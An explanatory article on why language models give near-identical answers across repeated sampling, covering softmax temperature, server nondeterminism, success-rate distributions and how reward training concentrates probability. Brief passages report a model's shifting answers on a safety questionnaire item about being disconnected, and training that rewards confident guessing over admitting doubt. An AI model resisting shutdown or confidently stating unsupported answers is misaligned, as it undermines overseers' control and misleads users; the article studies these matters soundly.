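# Why language models answer some prompts almost identically every time, and what that means for evaluation by repeated sampling

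## How a model's answer is sampled, and what "near-deterministic" means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next and, in ordinary use, picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, though very often it doesn't. It answers some questions correctly every time, gives the same wrong answer to others every time, and gives a mixture of answers to the rest. Evaluators see this pattern when they put each question to a model several times, a practice called repeated sampling. The conclusions they can draw from it depend on where the variation comes from and why it is so often missing.

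A riddle that spread online in early 2026 shows all of this on a small scale. It asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave each model the riddle ten times, using the provider's default settings and forcing a choice between "drive" and "walk". Claude Opus 4.6 answered "drive" all ten times, GPT-5.2 answered "walk" all ten times, and GPT-5 answered "drive" seven times and "walk" three times. Wunderlich had also asked each model once beforehand, but that single answer did not reliably predict the later ones. Perplexity's Sonar got it right and then failed all ten times, while GLM-4.7 got it wrong and then succeeded six times out of ten.

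The pattern of answers depends on the whole prompt, not just on the model or the question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 20 trials of a version of the riddle under each of three system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question. When the system prompt contained only an instruction to reason in a set structure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 20 times out of 20, and 100 out of 100 on a repeat. When the same instruction was part of a longer production prompt, the model was right 6 times out of 20 with one version of that prompt and 0 out of 20 with another.

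### From scores to a drawn token

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through a single step in detail. The network takes in the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

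$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. The sampler then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each token has a stretch of that interval as long as its probability, and the sampler picks the token whose stretch contains the number. That token is added to the input, and the calculation runs again for the next one.

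The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If two tokens hold practically all the probability, the formula reduces to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$ for the more likely token, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two logits. The table gives $p$ for gaps of 4 and 1, along with the chance that ten independent draws all give that token.

| Temperature | Gap of 4: leader | Gap of 4: ten out of ten | Gap of 1: leader | Gap of 1: ten out of ten |
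|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 97% | 80.7% | 12% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 83% | 73.1% | 4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 28% | 62.2% | 1% |

So sampling can be on and still almost never change the outcome. The random draw works the same way in both halves of the table, and only the gap in logits differs. Because that gap is in an exponent, a modest lead in logits becomes a very large lead in probability.

Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the rest to zero and rescales. If there are two tokens whose logits differ by 4, and p is 0.95, the more likely token has a probability of 0.982 at temperature 1. That already exceeds p, so only that token is kept, and a nearly certain draw becomes certain. At temperature 2 its probability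 is only 0.881, so both tokens are kept.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers "temperature 0" usually treats it as a special case and decodes greedily or nearly so. Under greedy decoding the size of the gap does not matter, so a token that leads by 0.002 is chosen as surely as one that leads by 4. Ten identical greedy answers are therefore no evidence that the probability is concentrated. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), an earlier study of the car-wash riddle, used a temperature of 0.7 because deterministic decoding would have pushed every condition towards all-or-nothing results.

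A blog post from about January 2025, *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, checks the arithmetic against a real model. Mount Bartle Frere in Queensland is 1,611 metres high according to a 2016 survey, but many websites still give the older figure of 1,622. After GPT-4o had produced "1,", it gave "611" a probability of 99.3% and "622" a probability of 0.7%, a logit gap of about 5. Asked for the height 500 times at temperature 1, it gave the correct figure 494 times and the outdated one 6 times. The probabilities predict three or four outdated answers, so six is well within chance. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, put 75% on the right figure and 24% on the old one, a logit gap of a little over 1. Ten draws from that model would all give the right figure only about 6% of the time.

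### Counting answers instead of strings

The mountain is an unusually clean case, because the whole answer hangs on one token. Most responses run to dozens or thousands of tokens, and many different texts amount to the same answer. The probability of one text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The probability of an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum of that product over every text $y$ that expresses it:

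$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ expresses } a} \; \prod_n p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

The probabilities of all possible answers together make up the prompt's answer distribution under the given sampling settings. Nobody can compute the sum directly because there are too many possible texts. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Evaluators therefore estimate the distribution by drawing samples and counting how often each answer appears.

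The success rate, written q, is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. The modal answer is the most frequent one in the samples, and agreement is the share of samples that give it. For GPT-5 on the car-wash riddle, the estimated success rate is 0.7, the modal answer is "drive" and the agreement is 0.7. For GPT-5.2, the estimated success rate is 0, the modal answer is "walk" and the agreement is 1. A prompt is near-deterministic for a model when almost all the probability lies on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. The riddle looks near-deterministic for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, although their success rates are at opposite ends of the scale.

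"Stably right", "stably wrong" and "mixed" describe a set of samples, so they mean little without the number drawn. A prompt with a success rate of 0.9 still produces ten correct answers out of ten about 35% of the time. "Stably wrong" also requires the same wrong answer each time. A model that fails every time with a different wrong answer has a success rate of 0, but its answers vary. Published tallies often miss this difference because they record only right and wrong. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), for instance, a set of 200 questions about a chemistry simulator, lists 40 as always wrong, 42 as always right and 118 as varying for GPT-5.1 with a tool set-up over four reruns. The riddle allows only one wrong answer, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports stably wrong cases where more than one wrong answer was possible. On two questions from GPQA, a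 collection of very hard multiple-choice science questions, every experimental run that included them ended with all samples on option C, although the answer key had B.

Counting by meaning makes a large difference, because wording varies far more than answers do. At many steps in a sentence, several tokens are about equally good, and the sampler's choice among them doesn't affect the answer. The raw data behind the car-wash test, Opper's *10x run results*, include a model that recommends walking because it saves fuel in one sample and because it avoids the hassle of parking in another. No two of the visible explanations match, but all ten answers are "walk". Nearly the same text can also lead to different answers. Sonar wrote much the same essay about the energy used in food production in every run, but on the single first call that essay had ended in "drive" instead of "walk".

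For the same reason, measuring how much the texts differ is a poor substitute for counting answers. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) scores the dissimilarity of 30 responses to each question on a scale where 0 means identical. Four questions with checkable answers scored between 0.063 and 0.187, and all 30 responses to each were correct. A question about moral realism, which philosophers have never settled, scored 0.197. The score barely separates that question from the highest-scoring checkable one, whose answer never changed.

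Deciding which texts share a meaning can go wrong too. For multiple-choice questions, a program can pick out the letter. For open questions, researchers often use a second language model. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of lists that AI search tools return, used one to merge different names for the same item. Two annotators checked 180 of the runs and found errors affecting the full ordered list in 1.1% of them. Missing a merge makes answers look less alike than they are, while merging different items makes them look more alike. Semantic entropy, a measure of confidence discussed in a later section, also depends on grouping texts by meaning.

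### Why outputs can differ at temperature 0

The variation described so far comes from the random draw. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes that draw, but the output can still vary, contrary to what many users long assumed. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs.

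Atil and colleagues also measured agreement twice, once on the raw strings and once on the answers extracted from them. On a task about humorous misspellings of band and film names, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 95.2% of the questions, but it never produced the same string all ten times. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half the questions. Agreement tended to be lower where responses were longer. They could only speculate about the cause, since they reached most of the models through other companies' servers. A good clue was that Llama-3-8B was perfectly repeatable when they ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations.

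Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced the nondeterminism to the way servers batch requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and its low-level routines split up long sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The load on the server therefore changes the order of additions for everyone on it, and users can't see or control that load. Many engineers had blamed the parallel threads of a graphics processor, which can finish in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on such a processor gives identical results down to the last bit.

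Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so an evaluator who had asked for the birthplace could count all 1,000 answers as matching. When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test load on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

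*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such batch-invariant routines. However, *DiFR* (2025) points out that their guarantee holds only while the model, software and processor type stay fixed, and commercial services often mix several of each.

This numerical noise matters very little for a near-deterministic prompt, and the softmax formula explains why. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times per setting on four models and recorded token probabilities instead of text. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities changed noticeably only where they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. In the two-token case at temperature 1, a small change in the logit gap shifts the leading token's probability, p, by p(1 − p) times that change. This factor is 0.25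 at an even split and 0.018 at a gap of 4, about fourteen times smaller. Noise matters even less under greedy decoding, where it changes the output only if it reverses the order of the two tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it easily could, a recipe that continues with "eggs" at 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499, a logit gap of 0.002. A long response has many steps, though, and one near-tie among them is enough to change the rest of the text.

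Joshi and colleagues nevertheless oppose making deterministic inference the default. They argue that a single fixed output per prompt hides the model's uncertainty and its rare failures, and that evaluators should care whether the distribution of outputs is reproducible. This is a good argument against evaluating with greedy decoding alone, but a weaker one against batch-invariant routines, which work just as well with sampling on. With these routines, an evaluator can draw 1,000 answers from 1,000 recorded seeds and reproduce each of them exactly.

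Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for some current models. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1*, about a model Anthropic launched in September 2026, users must leave the temperature at 1.0 or unset. Users on OpenAI's forum, in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, report that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. Each call to such a model returns a single draw from its answer distribution.

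## How often models are always right, always wrong or in between

A model that scores 50% on a benchmark might have a success rate of 0.5 on every question, or it might answer half of the questions correctly every time and fail the other half every time. One run through the benchmark can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator has to sample each question repeatedly, estimate its success rate and see how the rates are spread between 0 and 1. Real models fall between the two extremes, and their position depends on the model, the temperature and how much the model writes before it answers.

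### A distribution with two peaks

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analyzed millions of graded answers from many models and benchmarks, including about 1,000 answers per model to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. Wang grouped models of similar accuracy, pooled the answers within each group and calculated the share of correct answers to each question. These shares cluster near 0 and near 1 for the better models, while the distribution for very weak models usually has a single peak.

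A Beta distribution fits the shares well. Beta distributions are a standard family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set the shape, and the height of the curve at a success rate u is proportional to

$$u^{a-1}(1-u)^{b-1}$$

The Beta(a, b) curve has a single hump when a and b are both well above 1, and rises towards both ends when both are below 1. Wang proposes Beta(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, both are below 1 and the curve always peaks at the two ends. Accuracy is the only parameter, and it determines how much of the weight is at each end.

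The same curve has a simpler description in terms of repeated draws. Pick a question at random and sample an answer. It is correct with probability p. A correct answer is a sign that this question suits the model, so the chance that the next answer is also correct goes up. Under Beta(p, 1 − p), after k correct answers in a row it is (p + k)/(1 + k). For a model with p = 0.5, the chance of ten correct answers out of ten is therefore

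$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{5}{6} \times \dots \times \frac{19}{20} \approx 0.176$$

The model answers 17.6% of the questions correctly in all ten samples and, by symmetry, another 17.6% incorrectly in all ten. If every question had a success rate of exactly 0.5, each share would be 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. The table gives the other outcomes, and both of its columns describe a model that scores 50%.

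| Correct answers out of ten | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Every question at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (and likewise 10) | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 (and likewise 9) | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| 2 (and likewise 8) | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| 3 (and likewise 7) | 6.5% | 11.7% |
| 4 (and likewise 6) | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 24.6% |

An even split between right and wrong answers is the most common result in the right-hand column and the least common under the Beta curve. About 65% of the questions in the Beta column still get mixed results over ten samples, so the curve's two peaks don't mean that nearly all questions are near-deterministic. The balance between the peaks changes with accuracy. At p = 0.8, the curve gives ten correct answers out of ten for 54% of questions and none for 3%.

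The share of questions that a model gets always right or always wrong also depends on the number of samples. With 100 draws per question instead of ten, the shares at p = 0.5 drop from 17.6% to 5.6% at each end, because a question with a success rate of 0.98 will probably produce at least one wrong answer in 100 attempts. The curve contains no questions with a success rate of exactly 0 or 1, so both shares keep falling as the number of samples grows. The MATH500 data look similar at the lower end, where most of the questions that weak models nearly always fail still have success rates above zero over 1,000 attempts.

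The fit pools results across models, which can hide how consistent each one is. If one model in a group of two always solves a question and the other never does, the group's share for that question is 0.5, even though each model gets the same result every time. Because averaging fills in the middle of the curve this way, a single model can be more sharply two-peaked than its group. The fit is therefore best read as describing a typical model at a given accuracy.

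The Beta(p, 1 − p) form itself also has exceptions. When Wang let a and b vary freely, their sum tended to fall as accuracy rose, and a smaller sum means fewer questions between the peaks. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers general knowledge, models near chance level do not follow the curve. A model that picks uniformly among four options has a success rate of 0.25 on every question, which gives a single peak at 0.25. For questions that no model answers correctly, Wang suggests setting the success rate to exactly 0 instead of taking it from the curve. Distilled models, trained on another model's outputs, tend to have less extreme success rates than other models of the same accuracy.

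### Repeated judgments and unanimous errors

Two peaks also appear when language models grade other models' outputs. Evaluators often use models this way, and some take the majority of several judgments. Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, collected 11 judgments per item and counted how many were correct. They used GPT-4 on JudgeBench, a test for automated judges, and Llama-3.3-70B on HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up content. On both tests, the counts clustered near 0 and near 11. A binomial distribution missed both peaks because it assumes that every item has the same success rate, and so predicts a single peak somewhere in between.

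This difference affects how much majority voting helps. If a judge were right with probability 0.6 on every item, a majority of 11 judgments would be wrong about 25% of the time, and with enough votes the error would disappear. Qu and colleagues found that the actual error rate stayed about the same as they added votes. This happens because voting between two options reduces error on items where the success rate is above 0.5 but increases it on items where the rate is below 0.5. Under the Beta(0.6, 0.4) curve, about 38% of items are below 0.5, so even unlimited voting would only reduce the error from 40% to 38%.

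Qu and colleagues explain the two peaks by assuming two kinds of items, easy and hard, each with its own Beta distribution. Their model matches the data closely after being fitted to 100 labelled items. But it has five adjustable parameters, and a single Beta distribution can also have two peaks, so the fit doesn't show that items come in two kinds.

The success rates that Wang plotted don't show whether a model's wrong answers repeat. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, recorded the answers themselves. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over a series of steps, in an order set by the sampler instead of from left to right. The study ran two Dream models and two LLaDA models on 100 questions from each of four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times,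 for a total of 32,000 runs.

In 84% of the 1,600 combinations of model and question, all 20 runs ended in the same answer. Only 3.5% produced three or more different answers. The Beta(p, 1 − p) curve predicts far less agreement. The most frequent answer was correct in about 64% of cases, and at that accuracy the curve predicts that only about 30% of questions would come out all right or all wrong in 20 draws. Even at 90% accuracy, it predicts about 70%. Diffusion samplers may introduce less randomness than ordinary samplers, so the 84% figure may not apply to other models.

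Amador Díaz López counts 78 stably wrong cases, which make up 4.9% of the sample and 13.4% of the cases in which the most frequent answer was wrong. In 77 of the 78, all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer. On twelve questions, at least two of the models were stably wrong.

These figures understate how many errors were unanimous. The study's definition of stably wrong requires at least 90% of the runs to agree and the text to settle early within each run. The second condition excludes many cases where the model filled in its answer late but gave the same wrong one every time. In the study, the most common answer was wrong in about 580 cases, and the runs disagreed in only 256 cases, whether the most common answer was right or wrong. At least 325 or so of the errors must therefore have been unanimous, which is more than half of the errors and about a fifth of the whole sample.

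### Small models are less consistent

Results for small models look different at first. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) ran a range of open models ten times on each question of MMLU-Redux, a four-option test derived from MMLU. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) were consistent on 53% to 79% of the questions, while three models with roughly 50 to 70 billion were consistent on 96% to 99%.

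Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the share of consistent answers from 53% to 11% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 98% to 94% for Llama 3.3 70B. Softmax gives this result if the larger model's top option usually has a much higher logit than the others and the smaller model's does not.

The counts also allow a rough check of the Beta curve on each model separately rather than on pooled results. The next table uses the results at temperature 1.0. Its fourth column gives the share of questions that Beta(p, 1 − p) predicts will have nine or ten correct answers out of ten, where p is the model's accuracy.

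| Model | Accuracy | Nine or ten correct | Beta curve | Same wrong answer nine or ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 10% | 21% | 1% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 47% | 24% | 24% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | 43% | 39% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 78% | 66% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 82% | 77% | 68% | 10% |

The weakest model's results are less two-peaked than the curve and the strongest models' results are more so, which agrees with Wang's finding that a + b falls as accuracy rises. The last column is more worrying. Under the curve for Llama 3.3 70B, at most 6% of questions would get nine or ten wrong answers of any kind, but the model gave the same wrong answer nine or ten times on 16%. It was wrong on about a fifth of the questions, and most of those errors were steady. Llama 3 8B was wrong much more often, but its errors were almost never steady.

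These models differ in more than size. Llama 3 8B is a base model, trained only to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version is far more consistent at the same size. The test questions are also more likely to have been in the larger models' training data, as Pinhanez and colleagues acknowledge. Two oddities in the data also call for caution. Mixtral's accuracy varied between repetitions by a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is hard to reconcile with its 99% consistency unless one of the ten runs went badly wrong. And IBM's Granite models with 2 and 8 billion parameters have the same figures as each other at all three temperatures, so one set is probably a copying error.

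A model with low accuracy can still answer consistently. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, an earlier version of the work by Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), includes 1,273 five-option questions from American medical licensing exams. Mistral 7B Instruct got 32% of them right at temperature 0.3, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, but it was steadily right on 23% of the questions and steadily wrong on 54%. A model that guesses at random each time would have a success rate near 0.2 on every question, while a model that guesses once and repeats that answer would have a rate of 0 or 1 on each. Both would average about 20%, so a two-peaked distribution does not prove that a model has learned the material behind the questions it always gets right.

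### Steady and varying errors in longer reasoning

In most of those runs, Pinhanez and colleagues cut each response off after three tokens, which is enough for a letter but not for reasoning. Current models often reason at length before they answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, let models reason and measured how much of their error was steady and how much varied.

They use a decomposition from statistics:

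$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors come entirely from variance.

The car-wash riddle shows how error-incoherence is calculated. GPT-5 gave the correct answer, "drive", seven times and "walk" three times. If "drive" is the pair (1, 0) and "walk" is (0, 1), the average answer is (0.7, 0.3). The squared bias is the squared distance from this average to the correct answer, which is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The variance is the mean squared distance of the ten answers from their average. That distance is 0.18 for each "drive" and 0.98 for each "walk", so the variance is 0.42. The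 total error is 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60, and the error-incoherence is 0.42/0.60 = 0.7. GPT-5.2 answered "walk" all ten times, so it has an error of 2, no variance and an error-incoherence of 0.

On a question with only two possible answers, error-incoherence always equals the success rate (as long as there is some error to divide by), which explains the 0.7. A model that fails one time in twenty on such a question has an error-incoherence of 0.95, because its failures are too rare to be consistent. The measure can therefore rise just because a model has improved, which affects how to read some of the results.

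Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included GPQA's science questions, MMLU, a questionnaire on safety-related attitudes, and SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and its score depends on which automated tests the repaired code passes. They drew at least 30 samples per question. Their main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic version of the decomposition, but the squared version shows the same trends. On GPQA and MMLU they also varied the prompt, using ten sets of worked examples with three samples per set. The variance on those two tests therefore includes the effect of changing the examples and overstates how much the answers to one fixed prompt would vary.

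The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the average length of a model's reasoning on a question, for every model and every kind of task. Questions with longer reasoning tended to be harder, and models answered them less accurately. On a two-answer question, lower accuracy would reduce error-incoherence, so the increase is unlikely to be a result of how the measure is calculated.

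To control for difficulty, they also split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The two halves had similar accuracy, but the longer half was considerably more incoherent. On SWE-bench, the same was true of attempts with more actions. Length and incoherence are therefore related even when the question stays the same, but this comparison doesn't show which causes the other. Long reasoning may make a model's answers more scattered, or a model that is split between two answers may write more before giving one.

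The effect of model size is less clear. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On the easy questions, a larger share of their remaining error was steady, but a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy, and the Llama 3 family did not follow it. Some of the increase may come from the arithmetic above, because success rates on these questions also rose. Still, the steady part of the error on these questions shrank faster than the varying part.

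A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. With 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias did not change. Repeated judging has the same limit, because combining samples reduces the errors that vary between samples but not the consistent ones.

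Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at long and complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For example, on the safety questionnaire's item about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every sample, though the researchers chose this item because its variance was among the highest. Their evidence is good for tasks like those they tested, which have a known right answer that training pushed the models towards. They also point out that a badly specified training objective would add a steady error, which would come to dominate as models became more capable.

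## Why probability gathers on one answer

An answer needs a lead of roughly 4 logits over its rivals to come up ten times in a row. Facts repeated in many documents get a lead that large from pretraining alone. Rarely mentioned facts usually don't, yet instruction-tuned models often answer questions about them just as consistently. Much of that extra consistency comes from post-training.

### Repetition in the training text

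Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, a stage known as pretraining. For each token, the training procedure charges a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a share $f_i$ of the passages resembling some prompt continue with token $i$. The average loss over those passages is

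$$-\sum_i f_i \ln p_i$$

and it is smallest when $p_i = f_i$ for every token. A perfect text predictor would therefore reproduce the frequencies in its training text, and the logit gap between two continuations would be the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. A continuation 49 times as common as its only rival would get a gap of 3.9 and a probability of 98%.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. If 49 passages repeat a misconception for every one that corrects it, the misconception gets a probability of 98%. Real models only approximate this ideal, because most prompts never occur word for word in the training text and the model has to generalize from similar passages.

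Models have less information about rare facts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) points out that models recall popular facts better, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they make more errors about rare medical conditions. In such cases, a good text predictor should spread its probability over several guesses. Base models mostly do this, but instruction-tuned models often don't.

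### The first token of the answer

In a short factual answer, most of the uncertainty is at the first token. Sok and colleagues measured it as entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. For Llama-3.1 8B on trivia questions, entropy was highest at the first answer token and dropped sharply after it. Some drop is inevitable, because the start of a name narrows the options for the rest. But the entropy of the first token alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer.

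AUROC measures how well a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. First-token entropy had a reported AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85 on English questions across 16 models.

The distribution over short answers is therefore close to the distribution over their first tokens. If an answer's first token has a probability of 0.7 and the next two have 0.99 each, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.69.

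Sok and colleagues tested how many errors depend on this one token. Their method, First-Token Cueing, starts the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and lets the model continue with greedy decoding. They ran it on 16 open instruction-tuned models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, using three English question sets. Their main results exclude one-token answers because the cue would be the entire answer.

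The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected was between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than lengthening the cue did.

The identity of the token matters. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, but a generic opening phrase made no difference.

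The cue does leak information, though. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris on hearing that the name starts with P. To test for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as a city, and whose correct first tokens had about equal probability under the model. They used only questions whose correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates. They supplied each question's own first token in one trial and its partner's in another.

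Both cues changed the answer about equally often, in 74% and 78% of cases for Llama-3.1 8B. But the four models tested continued from the correct token with lower entropy in 60% to 67% of cases, against the 50% expected if the cue worked only as a hint. This suggests some of the facts were stored but not recalled. The preference is modest, though, and the models probably corrected some of the errors by making an informed guess from the cue. They also rarely found the correct start unaided, because they usually continued their own wrong start with even more confidence.

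Greedy decoding can also give a wrong answer when the correct one is more probable overall, because the correct answer's probability can be split across several first tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin the correct answer. In its example, the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" has a probability of 24%, "C" has 13% and "St" has 12%, and the correct openings together have about 50%. The wrong opening "Mos" has 31%, more than any single correct opening, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would start on a correct opening about half the time.

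In nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers occurred even though the model assigned a probability of at least 0.2 to openings of the correct answer. This share rose with model size. About four-fifths of these errors began with a correct token but continued incorrectly, for instance as "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington". In the remaining fifth, the first token was already wrong. The average probability of that wrong token rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of every size.

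Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, rather than size alone, concentrates probability on one answer. The comparison is imperfect because base models often began with filler words, so their first token was often not part of an answer. It also includes only cases where the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2. No wrong token could then exceed 0.8, which excludes wrong answers that a model gives almost every time.

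### How rewards sharpen the distribution

After pretraining, developers train models further to produce responses that earn a high score, or reward. The reward may come from human raters, from a model that imitates them or from an automatic check. Many training recipes also include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give the general objective, which for one prompt amounts to choosing the distribution π that maximizes

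$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

$\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ before this training, $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards, and $r(y)$ is its reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. β sets the strength of the penalty.

The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

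$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ shows that it is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. For any two responses A and B,

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Suppose a model initially splits 60/40 between two answers, the reward for the leading answer is higher by 1, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e⁴, or about 54.6, which raises them from 1.5 to about 82 and the answer's probability to 98.8%. The chance that ten samples all give that answer rises from 0.6% to 89%.

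Probability can gather on one answer even when the reward doesn't depend on which answer is true. If raters can't check the fact and happen to prefer the other answer, its probability rises from 40% to 97.3%.

Responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If a checker gives 0 to every answer a model can produce to a question, the optimal distribution for that question is the one the model started with. Consistent errors must therefore have another source. The reward may favour a wrong answer, or training on some questions may change the model's behaviour on others. One likely route, according to Hu and colleagues, is that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing more than admitting doubt. A model that has learned to give definite answers may also give them when it has little information.

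### More confident answers, and more confident errors

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of this effect on factual questions. Huang and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from the PopQA and TriviaQA datasets. Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding. They measured the model's confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more.

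The last two columns of the table follow from their counts and give the share of all such confident answers that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 3% | 11% |
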